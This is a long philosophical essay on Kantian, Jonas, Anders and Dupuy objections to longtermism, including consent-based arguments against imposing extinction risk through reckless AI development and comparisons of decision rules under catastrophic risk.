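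The argument from dignity does not rule out giving $100 to AI safety, since the donor does not kill or sell anyone. The donor is choosing whom to help, and Kant treats helping others as an imperfect duty, which leaves people some latitude about whom to help and how much. Bader complains that theories based on value remove this latitude by requiring people to do good whenever they can. Fritz turns a related complaint, which Bernard Williams made about utilitarianism, against longtermists. Williams objected that an agent responsible for everything they fail to prevent has no projects left of their own. These points count against the strong longtermist's claim that donors *must* put the far future first, but they leave donors free to do so if they want.

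### Using the living for the sake of the species

Kant's formula of humanity forbids treating anyone merely as a means and requires treating everyone as an end as well. Critics argue that longtermism violates it when a present person has to suffer for the sake of humanity's distant potential, because that person did not choose the sacrifice and gains nothing from it, and no later happiness can compensate them.

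Christopher Coenen and Reinhard Heil, who study the social effects of technology in Karlsruhe, made a version of this charge in 2014 against transhumanism, since longtermism did not yet have a name. According to Fritz, they argue that transhumanists claim descent from the Enlightenment but misunderstand its idea of an autonomous ethics. In their view, transhumanists use human beings merely as a means to subjugate nature, and humans end up as appendages of technology, losing the emancipation it might have brought.

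Fritz extends the charge to longtermism by asking when the potential is supposed to be fulfilled. Transhumanists see enhancement as an endless process, so each generation is a step towards a later one and none lives to see the fulfilment. Fritz also cites Karl Popper, the Vienna-born philosopher of science, who argued against making one generation's suffering a means to another's happiness.

This is an awkward argument for a Kantian, because Kant noticed the same feature in his own philosophy of history. In "Idea for a Universal History" (1784), he described humanity as developing its capacities over many generations, with the earlier ones seeming to toil only for the later ones, who alone will live in the finished building. He found this strange but unavoidable for a species that outlives its members. Müller compared longtermism to Hegel, but Kant's essay is a closer match, because Kant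 offers a hope that people can work for rather than a guaranteed result.

Kantians also disagree about enhancement. In *Kant and Transhumanism* (2022), Dominik Bär of the Ruhr University Bochum argues that Kant's ethics can support it as part of an imperfect duty to perfect oneself, a justification he says utilitarians cannot use. But it justifies less than Bostrom wants. Kant recognised two ends that are also duties, one's own perfection and the happiness of others, and denied that anyone could have a duty to perfect somebody else. On Bär's reading, a person might have reason to improve their own memory, but a society that never produced posthumans would not have failed in any duty to the species.

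Kant's formula of humanity plainly condemns the killings that Torres feared from a believer who thought utopia was near. But the charge of using people merely as means fits charitable giving badly. A donor who moves money from bednets to AI safety leaves children unprotected, which may be wrong, but the donor isn't using those children, because the plan would work just as well if they did not exist. Neglecting people and using them are different wrongs, and the critics who quote Kant often confuse the two.

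### People who do not exist yet

A third objection is the person-affecting view stated as a claim about duty. People who never exist have no complaint, so no one breaks a duty to them by not making their existence possible.

Some critics go further and deny duties even to people who will certainly exist. *A Kantian perspective on moral duty concerning far distant generations* (Alberto Morán Roa, 2025) examines one of them, Hyde, whose critique of MacAskill's book calls it "utter folly" to think that anyone has obligations concerning what is a million years away. Hyde argues that Kant's formula of humanity protects conscious, autonomous persons who are alive. He also argues that nobody can do anything in particular for people so far in the future, so by Kant's principle that "ought implies can", nobody has a duty to.

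Morán Roa, writing with climate change in mind in the Spanish Kant journal *Con-Textos Kantianos*, thinks both reasons confuse two levels that Kant distinguished, people as they appear in space and time and people as free moral agents. The formula concerns humanity as moral agency, which does not depend on when someone is born. Hyde would be right if "humanity" meant the members of the species whom one can meet. Morán Roa draws here on Katrin Flikschuh, who argues that the right to freedom cannot rest on facts about people as members of a biological species.

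Morán Roa's answer about "can" is more unusual. Kant saw foreigners' enthusiasm for the French Revolution as a sign of a moral disposition in humanity, although it gave no guidance on how to act. Morán Roa compares this with thinking about distant generations. Reason makes a real demand that we care about people we cannot imagine, even though the demand includes no instructions. Kant called this kind of experience the sublime.

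That may explain why people feel moved by the far future, but, as Morán Roa admits, it does not tell them how to act. He also cites a point from Brian Barry that is more useful in practice: people may not know what their descendants will want, but they know some of the things that would harm them. Preventing extinction requires even less information, because people in the year 3000 would not want to be killed by a machine, whatever their other preferences.

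The objection therefore has a narrow but important target, the longtermist claim that unlived lives are losses. Morán Roa makes a good case that future people count if there will be any, but he does not show that anyone must ensure that they exist. Their moral standing cannot show this, because the question is whether there will be any such people. Longtermists need a further argument for the claim about unlived lives, but not for protecting a future population from misery or from an AI that would rule over it.

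Morán Roa proposes moving the whole matter from morals to law, because moral concern for distant generations motivates people too weakly. Kant wrote that love for all human beings is the greatest in extent and the smallest in degree, and people who willingly save for their grandchildren do little for strangers a thousand years off. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher suggested a "chain of love", in which each generation looks after the next. Critics objected that this would favour short-term adaptation to a warmer climate over stopping the warming.

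Morán Roa prefers a chain of laws, an idea taken from the Kant scholar Alice Pinheiro Walla. Pinheiro Walla argues that Kant's legal theory starts from the fact that embodied people share one limited planet, so one person's actions restrict another's freedom whatever the motives. Even people with good intentions therefore need laws, just as well-meaning drivers need traffic rules.

Pinheiro Walla's argument works best for people who share the Earth at the same time, such as refugees from a flooded coast and the states that might turn them away. People separated by a thousand years never compete for the same land, so her theory alone is not enough for Morán Roa's argument. The traffic comparison does fit AI, however, because several companies could each sincerely want to build superintelligence safely and still produce a race that endangers everyone. The state can enforce a duty on these companies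 whether or not they care about future generations.

### Would it matter to a Kantian if humanity ended?

Even if possible people have no claim to exist, Kant himself thought there was more to object to in extinction than the deaths it causes. In the *Methodology of the Teleological Power of Judgment*, an appendix to his third *Critique* (1790), he asks what the living world is for. Plants feed herbivores, herbivores feed carnivores, and humans use them all. Humans are nature's "ultimate end", he suggests, because they alone on Earth form a concept of ends and can arrange the rest of nature into a system of ends. But they have no special protection from nature's destructive powers, and no merely natural being can be a "final end", one that needs no further purpose to justify its existence.

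A few sections later in the *Critique of Judgement*, Kant does name the final end. It is the human being as a moral being, because nobody can sensibly ask what a being capable of a good will is for. He says in §86 that without such beings the whole of creation would be a mere wasteland, in vain and without a final end. He adds that neither happiness nor the ability to contemplate the world could give it one.

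This passage lets a Kantian agree with Parfit about his two nuclear wars, because only the war that kills everyone leaves a world without moral beings. Unlike Parfit's reason, Kant's is equally strong whether the survivors have a thousand or a billion years ahead of them, and it does not support settling the galaxy as fast as possible.

This basis is less secure than it looks. Kant thought human reason has to judge nature in terms of purposes, but he did not regard such judgements as knowledge of how the world came to be. He was also confident that other planets had inhabitants, in which case human extinction would not leave creation without a purpose. Fritz, following the historian Thomas Moynihan, notes that belief in a universally inhabited cosmos collapsed only after Kant had made humanity responsible for its own values. This basis is also in some tension with the *Groundwork* as Bader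 reads it, because a status that calls only for respect gives no obvious reason to ensure that someone always holds it.

Kant also did not think that survival mattered most. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he wrote that if justice perishes, there is no longer any value in human beings living on Earth. A longtermist therefore cannot use the wasteland passage to excuse injustice for the sake of survival.

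More recent philosophers who reject adding up lives have divided similarly over extinction. In "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?" (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. Only people who exist at some time can reject a principle, so she finds extinction wrong because of the early deaths and distress of those who live through it. On her view, as on Torres's, a painless and voluntary end would wrong nobody. In "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity itself has final value and that the fitting response is to try to sustain it, but that this gives us no reason to maximise the number of happy lives. Hans Jonas had defended a duty to preserve humanity decades earlier, on different grounds.

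### Risks that nobody agreed to bear

The Kantian idea that bears most directly on AI companies is about risk. Julian Nida-Rümelin, a Munich philosopher and former German minister of state for culture, developed it in *Risikoethik* (2012) with Benjamin Rath and Johann Schulenburg. He rejects expected value as the test of an acceptable risk, arguing that individual rights, such as the right to life and bodily integrity, limit which dangers one person may impose on another, whatever the total benefit. For example, a person has the right to gamble with their own savings but not with a neighbour's, even if the odds are the same.

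In Stockholm, Sven Ove Hansson reached a similar position. He argues that everyone has a provisional right not to face risks that others create, and that a person may be exposed to such a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's own advantage. Road traffic can meet this condition because nearly everyone travels, the rules bind all drivers, and voters can change them.

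The consent argument against reckless AI development applies these ideas to a case that neither theory was designed for.

1. Nobody may impose a serious risk of death on others without their consent, unless the risk belongs to an arrangement that is fair and works to the advantage of each.
2. A company that builds a superintelligence it cannot control imposes such a risk on everyone alive.
3. Hardly any of those people have agreed, they cannot move out of range, and the company could not compensate them afterwards.
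4. No fair system governs the risk or gives each person a share in the benefit.
5. So the company may not proceed, however large the benefit to others or to the future.

This argument does not depend on future people. Its premises about consent and compensation are hard to dispute, but the one about control is an empirical claim, and how serious the risk must be remains open. About 45 in every million inhabitants of the European Union die on the roads each year, or roughly a third of one per cent over a lifetime. Greaves and MacAskill use a lower figure, 0.1%, for AI. A European who accepts traffic therefore cannot reject AI development at 0.1% on the size of the risk alone, and has to argue that the arrangement is unfair. At the surveyed researchers' 5%, the risk is about fourteen times that of the roads, and few people would need Hansson's condition to object.

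Suppose that a superintelligence would end nearly all disease and ageing, that building it today carries a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that seven years of further research would remove the danger. About 60 million people die each year, so around 420 million would die during the wait. A 5% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Anyone who counts only the living and maximises expected lives should therefore go ahead, but the consent argument forbids it. Longtermists would agree with the Kantian here, because a 5% chance of losing 10²⁴ future lives outweighs everything else in the calculation.

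Longtermism and Nida-Rümelin's approach disagree about races to build AI. A company might believe that its rival will otherwise build the system with a 6% risk of extinction, while its own version would carry a 5% risk. If the company's success would stop the rival, racing has the higher expected value, and on the longtermist count the one-point reduction in risk is worth 10²² lives. Nida-Rümelin's approach does not permit the company to race, because the wrong a rival would commit does not entitle anyone to commit a lesser one. In this case, the ban on imposing grave risks is a firmer objection to reckless development than longtermism is. The company could answer that everyone, if asked, would prefer 5% to 6%. That may be true, but then the company ought to ask them, and most might prefer that a government stop both companies.

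Nida-Rümelin himself does not predict superintelligence. In *Digitaler Humanismus* (2018), he and Nathalie Weidenfeld argue that computers simulate thinking without having intentions of their own. This does not undermine the consent argument, which also applies to dangerous things that have no intentions. The owner of a badly built dam, for example, may not leave it above a village.

### The longtermist replies

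Longtermists answer that theories which refuse to add people up give implausible answers in ordinary emergencies. The American philosopher John Taurek, who rejected such adding, wrote in 1977 that he would toss a coin to decide whether to give a drug to one person who needs all of it or to five people who need a fifth each. Most people, including most Kantians, would save the five. Longtermists ask why, if numbers matter in that case, they should stop mattering when 10²⁴ people are at stake.

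One answer is that numbers count only between claims of similar strength. The Dutch philosopher Alex Voorhoeve defended such a view in 2014. On his view, many people facing death may outweigh one person facing death, but no number of headaches can. If a claim's strength also depends on how likely the help is to make a difference, the comparison with bednets changes. If a net costs $5 and saving a life costs $4,000, one net in 800 saves somebody, so each recipient gains a 1 in 800 chance of not dying. At an AI risk of 0.1%, spending $1 billion on safety gives each living person a chance of only 1 in 100,000, which is 125 times weaker. At 5%, the chance is 1 in 2,000. That is close enough to 1 in 800 that a view like Voorhoeve's could allow numbers to count, in which case the eight billion people who benefit would outweigh the children who receive nets.

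Someone who never lets numbers count would choose the nets in both cases. Such a critic must reject the argument from people now alive as well as the appeal to future lives, because both add up small chances across billions of people. Emma Curran raises this objection to longtermism in "Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk" (2022), since each future person gains only a minute chance of benefit from any intervention today. Longtermists may take this as a reason to distrust the refusal to aggregate, which would also count against many vaccines and safety regulations.

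Risk is also a problem for theories of rights. If rights forbid any action that might kill someone, nobody may drive. If they forbid only risks above a threshold, many small risks can each be allowed and still add up to a large one. For example, ten AI companies that each run an independent 0.5% risk of causing extinction together run a risk of nearly 5%. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill take the problem further in "The Paralysis Argument" (2021). Almost any action, even a drive to the shops, changes when some children are conceived and therefore who will live. It eventually leads to many deaths that would not otherwise have occurred, and prevents others. If causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, people should do as little as possible.

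This is a problem for anyone who treats all remote effects as harms done by the agent. It is less damaging to the case against reckless AI development, because a shopper has no idea whom the journey will harm, whereas a company knows who bears the risk if it believes its product might kill everyone. The Kantian turn to law also offers an answer to the threshold problem, since a regulator can limit the total risk across all companies, which no company can do by reflecting on its own duties.

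Finally, longtermists can concede part of the objection. Greaves and MacAskill already allow for absolute prohibitions, and in *What We Owe the Future* MacAskill warns readers against doing harm for the sake of better consequences. A longtermist can accept a ban on using people merely as means, and even on imposing grave risks without consent, and still hold that whatever money and time remain should go to the far future. This would answer the objections about means and risk, but it would not satisfy a Kantian who thinks that the duty to help others leaves room for choice, or who denies that the unborn lose anything by never existing. The two would then disagree about how people should spend what they are free to give away, though both could support a law that stops companies from risking everyone's lives.

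## Jonas, Anders and Dupuy: preventing extinction without counting future lives

Decades before the term "longtermism" existed, the German philosophers Hans Jonas and Günther Anders, who had been friends as students, argued that nobody may gamble with the survival of humanity. Jonas was thinking mainly of environmental ruin and biotechnology, and Anders of the atom bomb. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy has drawn on both since the early 2000s. All three put extinction at the centre of ethics without multiplying its probability by the number of future people.

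### Jonas's duty to nobody in particular

In *Technology and Responsibility*, an essay from the early 1970s, Jonas argued that modern technology had made possible kinds of action for which traditional ethics had no precedent. Earlier moralists could assume that there would always be people. Jonas developed the point in *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), published in English in 1984 as *The Imperative of Responsibility*. He words the book's central command in four ways, which are collected in the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)*. The simplest, in the English edition, is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." In another, he asks people to include the future integrity of human beings among the objects of their will.

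Jonas modelled this on Kant's test of whether everyone could act on a principle, but complained that the test has no time horizon. He thought it could not rule out one generation enjoying itself in a way that prevents later generations from existing, because he saw no contradiction in that.

Jonas argued that only something that exists can make a claim, so people who might never exist have no claim to exist. According to an essay in the journal Philosophy World Democracy, he wanted a responsibility that depends neither on rights nor on reciprocity. In his view, anyone who bears responsibility must make sure that others will exist who can bear it, so that responsibility does not disappear from the world. He thought people owe this to what he called the "idea of Man", not to any particular descendants.

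The duty therefore doesn't depend on the size of the future. A few hundred million people living on Earth indefinitely would fulfil it as well as a settled galaxy. Nor does the duty depend on happiness. Jonas worried that technology could make our descendants contented but incapable of responsibility. They would have no complaint, and a total utilitarian might call the result a success, but Jonas thought the people who made them that way would have failed in their duty.

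Jonas turns to biology to answer the harder question of why there should be responsible beings at all. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, traces this answer to Jonas's earlier book *The Phenomenon of Life*. An organism keeps its form only by constantly exchanging matter with its surroundings. It can fail at this and die, so, unlike a stone, it is concerned with its own continuation. Purposes therefore existed in nature long before humans did. Kant had thought a world without moral beings pointless, but Jonas thinks even a beetle has a purpose of its own. He holds that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, and that a world with purposes is infinitely better than one without. Humans stand above other living things only in that they alone can take responsibility for the rest.

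On Jonas's account, nothing is at stake for a computer because it has no metabolism. If AI replaced humanity and filled the galaxy with copies of itself, the result would have no value by his theory, however intelligent the copies were.

### What fear is for

Jonas's best-known idea is the "heuristics of fear", his rule that where the stakes are ultimate, the bad forecast should carry more weight than the good one. But he also thinks fear has an earlier use, which is to help people learn what they value, since they usually recognise it only when they imagine losing it. Someone who pictures a population bred for obedience discovers how much freedom matters to them, even if nobody ever breeds such a population. Jonas says a forecast used this way only has to be possible, because it serves as an illustration, not a proof.

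Jonas thought that the necessary fear arises by itself in the case of nuclear war, because everybody dreads a violent death. Hardly anyone feels that way about strangers born centuries from now. He therefore argued that people have a duty to imagine what might happen to these strangers, and a further duty to let the thought affect them. He called the result a "spiritual" fear and the process a sentimental education. AI falls between his two cases. It could kill people now living, as a nuclear war could, but there has been no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima to make people dread it.

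The decision rule rests on the facts that the stakes are enormous and that people's power to act has outgrown their ability to predict the consequences. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* describes a widening gap between action and prediction, in which apparently small decisions set off developments whose remote effects nobody can calculate from past experience. Jonas hoped that a science of "comparative futurology" would narrow the gap, but he did not expect the gap to close.

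A summary from STIAS, a research institute in Stellenbosch, South Africa, defends Jonas by questioning the usual advice to leave risks to experts in cost-benefit analysis. It argues that for catastrophic events, the experts' rules fail most common-sense tests of rationality, and the rough heuristics of ordinary people can sometimes be a better guide. Jonas's heuristic may be one of these, though he wanted it to be more than a useful tool.

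### Why humanity may not be a stake

Jonas bases his stricter claim on an argument about betting. He starts from the rule that nobody may bet with what belongs to someone else. But nearly everything people do puts someone else's interests at some risk, so this rule would stop all action. Jonas therefore relaxes it and forbids staking *everything* that others have. He makes an exception for a statesman, who may sometimes stake the whole existence of a nation to ward off the greatest evil, but never to achieve the greatest good, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.

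Jonas says that the great ventures of technology fall outside this exception because people undertake them to improve on what they already have or, at their most ambitious, to create a paradise on Earth, not to rescue what exists. The exception also extends no further than risks to a nation, since a statesman who risks everything can still assume that humanity will continue elsewhere. Someone who risks humanity itself cannot assume this, and Jonas denies that humanity has a right to commit suicide, whatever one thinks of an individual's right to do so. He concludes that "the existence or the essence of man as a whole" must never be a stake in a gamble.

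Jonas's prohibition goes further than the consent argument against reckless AI development. If all eight billion people voted for a dangerous experiment, nobody could complain that a company had imposed the risk on them, but Jonas would still forbid the experiment.

### Did Jonas anticipate Bostrom?

Müller remarks in a footnote that Bostrom's definition of existential risk is not really new, because Jonas had already expressed its main idea. The page Müller cites is from Jonas's argument about betting.

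Jonas's prohibition does resemble Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Jonas likewise sought to protect humanity's essence as well as its existence. Both men saw that humanity could lose everything that matters while people went on living, and both set such a loss apart from ordinary disasters, however large.

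But they disagree about what the second kind of loss is. Bostrom means lost potential, while Jonas means damage to what human beings already are. The Vienna selection includes Jonas's demand for an ethics of preservation rather than of progress and perfection. Bostrom might call it a success if humans redesigned themselves until nothing recognisably human remained, and a catastrophe if they banned such redesign for ever and lived modestly on Earth. Jonas might judge both cases the other way. They even define extinction slightly differently, since Bostrom counts the survival of any intelligent life that began on Earth, which might include a civilisation of conscious machines.

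Müller is therefore right about the first half of the definition and wrong about the second. The two concepts also differ in purpose, since Bostrom wants to know how much each action lowers the probability of a catastrophe, while Jonas wants to set a limit that no action may exceed.

### Objections to Jonas

Philosophers have mostly criticized Jonas for deriving a duty from facts about living things. Since Hume, many philosophers have held that no statement about what is the case can establish what ought to be. Jonas called this a dogma and argued that it is trivially true if one already conceives of nature as containing no value, as natural science does for its own purposes. Theis (2019) writes in *Hans Jonas’ Ethik der Verantwortung* that Jonas treats a theory of being as a precondition of ethics, although readers have mainly taken up his idea of responsibility for future generations.

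Jonas was less sure of the foundation than his tone suggests. In an endnote he admits that his axiom about purposes exploits "a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible alternatives". Dinneen reads this as deliberate public persuasion, motivated by political urgency rather than philosophical certainty. That may explain why Jonas wrote it, but someone without the preference still has no reason to accept the axiom.

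Even if purposes are good and people have responsibilities, it doesn't obviously follow that responsibility must continue for ever. A promise binds the person who made it, but it doesn't create a duty to ensure that people will always make promises. Jonas needs the metaphysics to close this gap, but ordinary morality is enough to condemn a company that risks killing everyone, because the victims exist.

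A more practical worry is paralysis. Someone can imagine almost any action leading to disaster, so a rule that favours the worst forecast could stop vaccines as well as weapons. Jonas can partly answer this objection, since his absolute ban covers only dangers to humanity as a whole. But that answer does not help when inaction is also dangerous. With climate change, for example, doing too little is a bigger problem than doing something rash, and a solution will need new technology.

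The most damaging charge against Jonas is that he sympathised with dictatorship. He doubted that democracies could impose the austerity he thought necessary and considered whether a well-meaning tyranny might do better. He wrote that political science might need a "new Machiavelli" who would teach in secret, and he discussed mass deception modelled on Plato's "noble lie". The American historian Richard Wolin draws attention to the benign tyranny, and Marianna Gensabella Furnari objects that coercion cannot produce a responsibility that has to arise from freedom.

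Dinneen answers that these passages are themselves an exercise in the heuristics of fear, in which Jonas describes tyranny so that readers will recoil from it and accept limits voluntarily while they still can. This reading is charitable and fits the book's method. But if Jonas conjured up one danger for its effect on readers, they may wonder whether he did the same with the others.

### Anders: a species that can die

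Günther Anders (1902–1992) argued that since Hiroshima, in August 1945, the human species has been mortal, as individuals always were. Quent (2024), in *Catastrophe and Totality*, traces how this changed Anders's idea of time. Nations and individuals had seemed to come and go within history, but now history itself could end, and it continued only as long as nobody used the bomb. Anders called the present a *Frist*, a reprieve. No later age of safety could follow it, because nobody can unlearn how to build the weapon, so people can only keep extending the reprieve.

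Longtermists, by contrast, expect the danger to pass after a few critical centuries, and their enormous estimates of future lives depend on this. If a 1% risk of extinction per century never went away, humanity could expect to last about a hundred more centuries. At ten billion births a century, that is a trillion lives, a trillionth of the 10²⁴ in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate. A permanent danger would not weaken Anders's argument, because it does not rely on counting future lives.

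Anders also explains why extinction is bad without appealing to lives that nobody will live. *Endzeitstimmungsbild* (Dries and Walker, 2023), an essay on his collected writings about the bomb, quotes his image of a cemetery without mourners. On this view, extinction would take away the past as well as the future, because the dead would die a second time when nobody was left to remember them.

Anders also tried to explain why people who know of such a danger do so little about it. He thought people can make far more than they can imagine, feel or take responsibility for, and called this difference the "Promethean gap". The effects of the bomb are too large for anyone to grasp emotionally. The division of labour makes this worse, because each worker sees only a small task and nobody feels responsible for the whole. Anders called the result "apocalypse-blindness".

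Longtermists agree with Anders that feelings fail at large scales, but they respond by relying on arithmetic. Anders wanted people to expand their imagination until they could grasp what they were making. He would have found little use in a figure like 10²⁴, which nobody can picture, though a longtermist can fairly answer that nobody can picture eight billion either.

Anders proposed a "product strike", modelled on the Hippocratic oath. Workers and scientists would promise to check whether a job contributed directly or indirectly to mass destruction, to refuse it if it did, and to tell others what such work involves. An AI researcher could take the same oath today. But Anders thought that a strike by one person was pointless. He also thought that basic research can always serve both good and bad ends, so stopping all of it on suspicion might sacrifice the good along with the bad.

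Anders disliked talk of humanity's "suicide", because some people build the weapons and others die from them. In 1964 the French writer Maurice Blanchot went further, objecting in a passage Quent discusses that the humanity which could be destroyed "does not yet exist as a whole", since it is divided into rulers and ruled. Both objections count against Jonas's phrase about humanity's right to suicide. They also apply to AI, which a handful of companies are developing while everybody else bears the risk.

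Dries and Walker note that Anders's obsession with the final explosion could blind him to catastrophes already under way, and that he saw fear of the end of the world as something of a luxury from the standpoint of the global South. In December 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident, he called for violence against the nuclear lobby, and even close allies would not follow him. Torres fears that a longtermist might kill for the sake of trillions of future people. Anders called for violence without counting any future people, so the temptation to use violence seems to come from believing, for whatever reason, that everything is at stake.

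Quent doubts that Anders's appeals can still work for climate change. Nuclear war would be a single event set off by an identifiable person, and a deadline makes sense if someone can still refuse to press the button. Warming comes from countless ordinary actions, and in the words of the Slovenian philosopher Alenka Zupančič, "The wrong button has already been pressed." AI might resemble the bomb if a laboratory decides to release a dangerous system, or the climate if a society hands over one decision after another to machines.

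### Dupuy: why a probability does not frighten anyone

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who taught at the École polytechnique in Paris and at Stanford, set out his position in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002). He thinks the main obstacle to preventing a catastrophe is disbelief. People may have all the information they need and still not believe what they know. Giving them a probability of catastrophe does not help, because they also learn from it that the catastrophe may well not happen.

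In *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement*, Dupuy (2022) explains his second complaint about probability with a fable by the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot. A sailor sets out in permanent fog across a body of water that might be a pond, a lake or an ocean. The far shore becomes visible only when it is a day's sailing away. The longer the sailor travels without seeing land, the more reason there is to think that the water is very large and the shore still far off. The sailor is therefore most confident that the shore is far off just before it appears.

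The effect depends on how the sizes are distributed. Suppose the chance of a crossing longer than *x* days is 1/*x*². After 10 days without land, the sailor should expect another 10 on average, and after 100 days, another 100. If the chance is 1/*x* instead, the expected remaining time is infinite from the start. If crossing times follow a bell curve, the expected remaining time shrinks as the crossing goes on.

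Dupuy finds the same pattern in financial bubbles and in the fraudster Bernard Madoff, who knew that his scheme had to collapse but found this harder to believe with each year it survived. He also sees it in technological optimism, where every success strengthens confidence in the next. The pattern can easily be extended to AI, where each new model that does no great harm makes the next one look safer, even if the next one goes on to cause a disaster.

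Dupuy's fable shows that the bell curve fails, and that in the 1/*x* case the expected value no longer gives a usable number, but it does not show that probability fails. The sailor who expects 100 more days is using a probability distribution correctly, and over many voyages the estimates would be right on average. Dupuy's point is stronger for extinction than for bubbles because extinction can happen only once, so being right on average does not help.

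### How enlightened doomsaying works

Dupuy's remedy is "enlightened doomsaying", in French *catastrophisme éclairé*. He asks people to reason about the future in an unfamiliar way.

1. People normally picture the future as a tree with many branches. The catastrophe sits on one of them, and because they could still take another, it does not seem real.
2. They should picture a single, fixed future instead, and place the catastrophe in it at an unknown date.
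3. From that point they look back at the present, as investigators do after an accident, and see which of today's decisions led to it.
4. The sight is bad enough and believable enough to make them act against it now.
5. They must not conclude that they have succeeded, or they will relax. So the catastrophe stays on the horizon, and they have to keep postponing it.

Anders had already written a story that works this way, and Dupuy likes to retell it. Noah has warned of the flood for years, but nobody listens. One day he puts on mourning clothes and tells the crowd he is mourning them because they will all die tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his door and offers to help build the ark, so that the prediction may become false.

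As the carpenter's remark implies, the main difficulty is that if step 4 works, the catastrophe does not happen and step 2 was false. The opposite forecast can also defeat itself, because people who are sure that nothing will happen take no precautions and may bring the disaster on. Jonas had written that people issue prophecies of doom to avert what they foretell, and that it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things turned out well.

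Dupuy tries to escape this problem by leaving the catastrophe partly undetermined. It has to appear inevitable, or nobody will take it seriously, but it must not be certain in the way a scientific prediction is, or people will give up. Declerck and Macraigne (2025), in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, compare this to a quantum state, in which a particle has no definite position until someone measures it. Dupuy uses this distinction to criticize the French "collapsologists" Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens, who treat the collapse of industrial society as a scientific certainty and, in his view, rule out any other future. Declerck and Macraigne think the quarrel arose largely because each side misread the other.

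Dupuy set out to replace probability, but it is doubtful that he succeeds. A catastrophe that is fated but might still not happen sounds a lot like a catastrophe with a probability. His method is more convincing as psychology than as logic. It may well get people to act, as Noah's mourning did, but it doesn't tell them which of the many imaginable catastrophes to treat as fated, and nobody can treat all of them that way at once.

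The paradox also makes warnings hard to judge afterwards. If no AI catastrophe occurs, some people will credit the warnings and others will call them hysterical, and the outcome alone cannot show who is right. The best evidence that the warnings helped would be a particular danger that researchers found and fixed because someone had warned of it.

### What Dupuy says about AI

In his 2022 essay, Dupuy places AI, synthetic biology and nanobiotechnology among the technologies on the road to the transhumanist utopia. He compares that utopia to the eye of a cyclone, which is perfectly calm but surrounded by winds that grow more violent as one approaches it. He presents Bostrom as the official philosopher of transhumanism and points to a trap in Bostrom's concept of existential risk. The road to a posthuman future is the one most likely to end in extinction, but refusing to take it also counts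 as an existential catastrophe.

This identifies a real tension in Bostrom's definition, but it is less fair to his advice, since he recommends delaying dangerous technologies until people know how to make them safe. As evidence of the danger, Dupuy also cites a 50% estimate by Martin Rees, the British Astronomer Royal at the time. But Rees was estimating whether present civilisation would survive to the end of the century, not whether anyone would.

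Dupuy does not dismiss the danger from AI, but in the same essay he writes that general nuclear war is still the most terrible threat. He adds that people should perhaps fear a long decline even more than a sudden end.

Dupuy's most useful point for the AI debate is about share prices, and he takes it from the American investor Peter Thiel, whom he calls an enlightened doomsayer. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if capitalism survives and nothing if it doesn't. An investor who privately gives capitalism a 10% chance should value the share at $10. But an investor who refuses to think about the other 90% considers only the cases in which a stock market still exists, and in all of them the share is worth $100. The investor therefore pays close to $100, and so the suppressed fear produces a boom. Shareholders in an AI company could reason the same way about extinction, since nobody would be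 left to suffer the loss, and the share price would then not reflect the risk at all.

### A one per cent chance of the end

Suppose a new technology has a 99% chance of saving 200 million people now alive and a 1% chance of killing all eight billion. Declining it would leave things as they are.

| View | Verdict | Risk at which the verdict changes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, counting only living people | Accept | About 2.4% |
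| Expected value, counting 10²⁴ future lives | Refuse | About 2 in 10¹⁶ |
| Jonas | Refuse | None, if the danger is a serious possibility |
| Anders | Refuse to work on it | None |
| Dupuy | Do not take comfort in the 99% | He gives none |

In the first row, the expected number of lives saved is 198 million, against 80 million lost. In the second, the expected loss is 10²² lives, which no benefit to the living could match. Greaves and MacAskill argue that their case also holds under risk aversion, and here risk aversion would only strengthen the refusal.

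Jonas refuses because preventing 200 million deaths, however welcome, is an improvement, and people are not entitled to risk everyone's existence for improvements. A longer list of benefits would not change his answer. Anders would object to the way the question is put, because an engineer can hear "one per cent" and go home untroubled, although some people are threatening to kill others. Dupuy would say that a 1% risk sounds safe and will sound safer with every uneventful year. His method leads towards refusal, but it is meant to keep a danger in view and has no rule for weighing that danger against 200 million deaths.

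In this example the longtermist and Jonas give the same answer, and in practice they would nearly always agree when the benefit goes to people now alive. They disagree when the benefit is a larger future. Suppose that without the technology humanity will stay on Earth for good, with 10¹⁴ people still to come, and that with it there will be 10²⁴. A simple expected-value calculation then favours going ahead even at a 99% risk of extinction, because 1% of 10²⁴ is a hundred million times 10¹⁴. Jonas refuses whether the risk is 99% or 1%. Longtermists will say that one should wait and make the technology safer, which is sensible if waiting is possible. If it isn't, anyone who follows the calculation must accept almost certain extinction, and critics who find Jonas's metaphysics strange have to decide whether it is stranger than that conclusion.

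### When every course is dangerous

The best reply to Jonas is that humanity is already at risk. Suppose that the new technology carries a 1% chance of extinction but would also protect against an engineered pandemic that has a 3% chance of killing everyone. Building the technology and not building it both gamble with humanity's existence, so an absolute ban on such gambles rules out both options and gives us no way to choose between them.

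The heuristics of fear doesn't help either, because there are now two bad forecasts to choose between. Jonas's exception for warding off the greatest evil looks more promising, but he allowed it only for a nation and on the assumption that the rest of humanity would survive.

The natural repair is to require people to take the course with the least risk of extinction when every course carries some. This keeps much of Jonas's view, since it counts no future lives and does not allow trading survival for prosperity. But it is very close to Bostrom's maxipok, and it requires comparing probabilities, which Jonas thought science could not yet do and which Dupuy distrusts. Under a strict application, even a one-in-a-billion difference in extinction risk outweighs the lives of 200 million people. Critics of the longtermist calculation call this fault fanaticism, and here it arises without multiplying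 probabilities by numbers of future lives. A sensible version would ignore differences too small to estimate.

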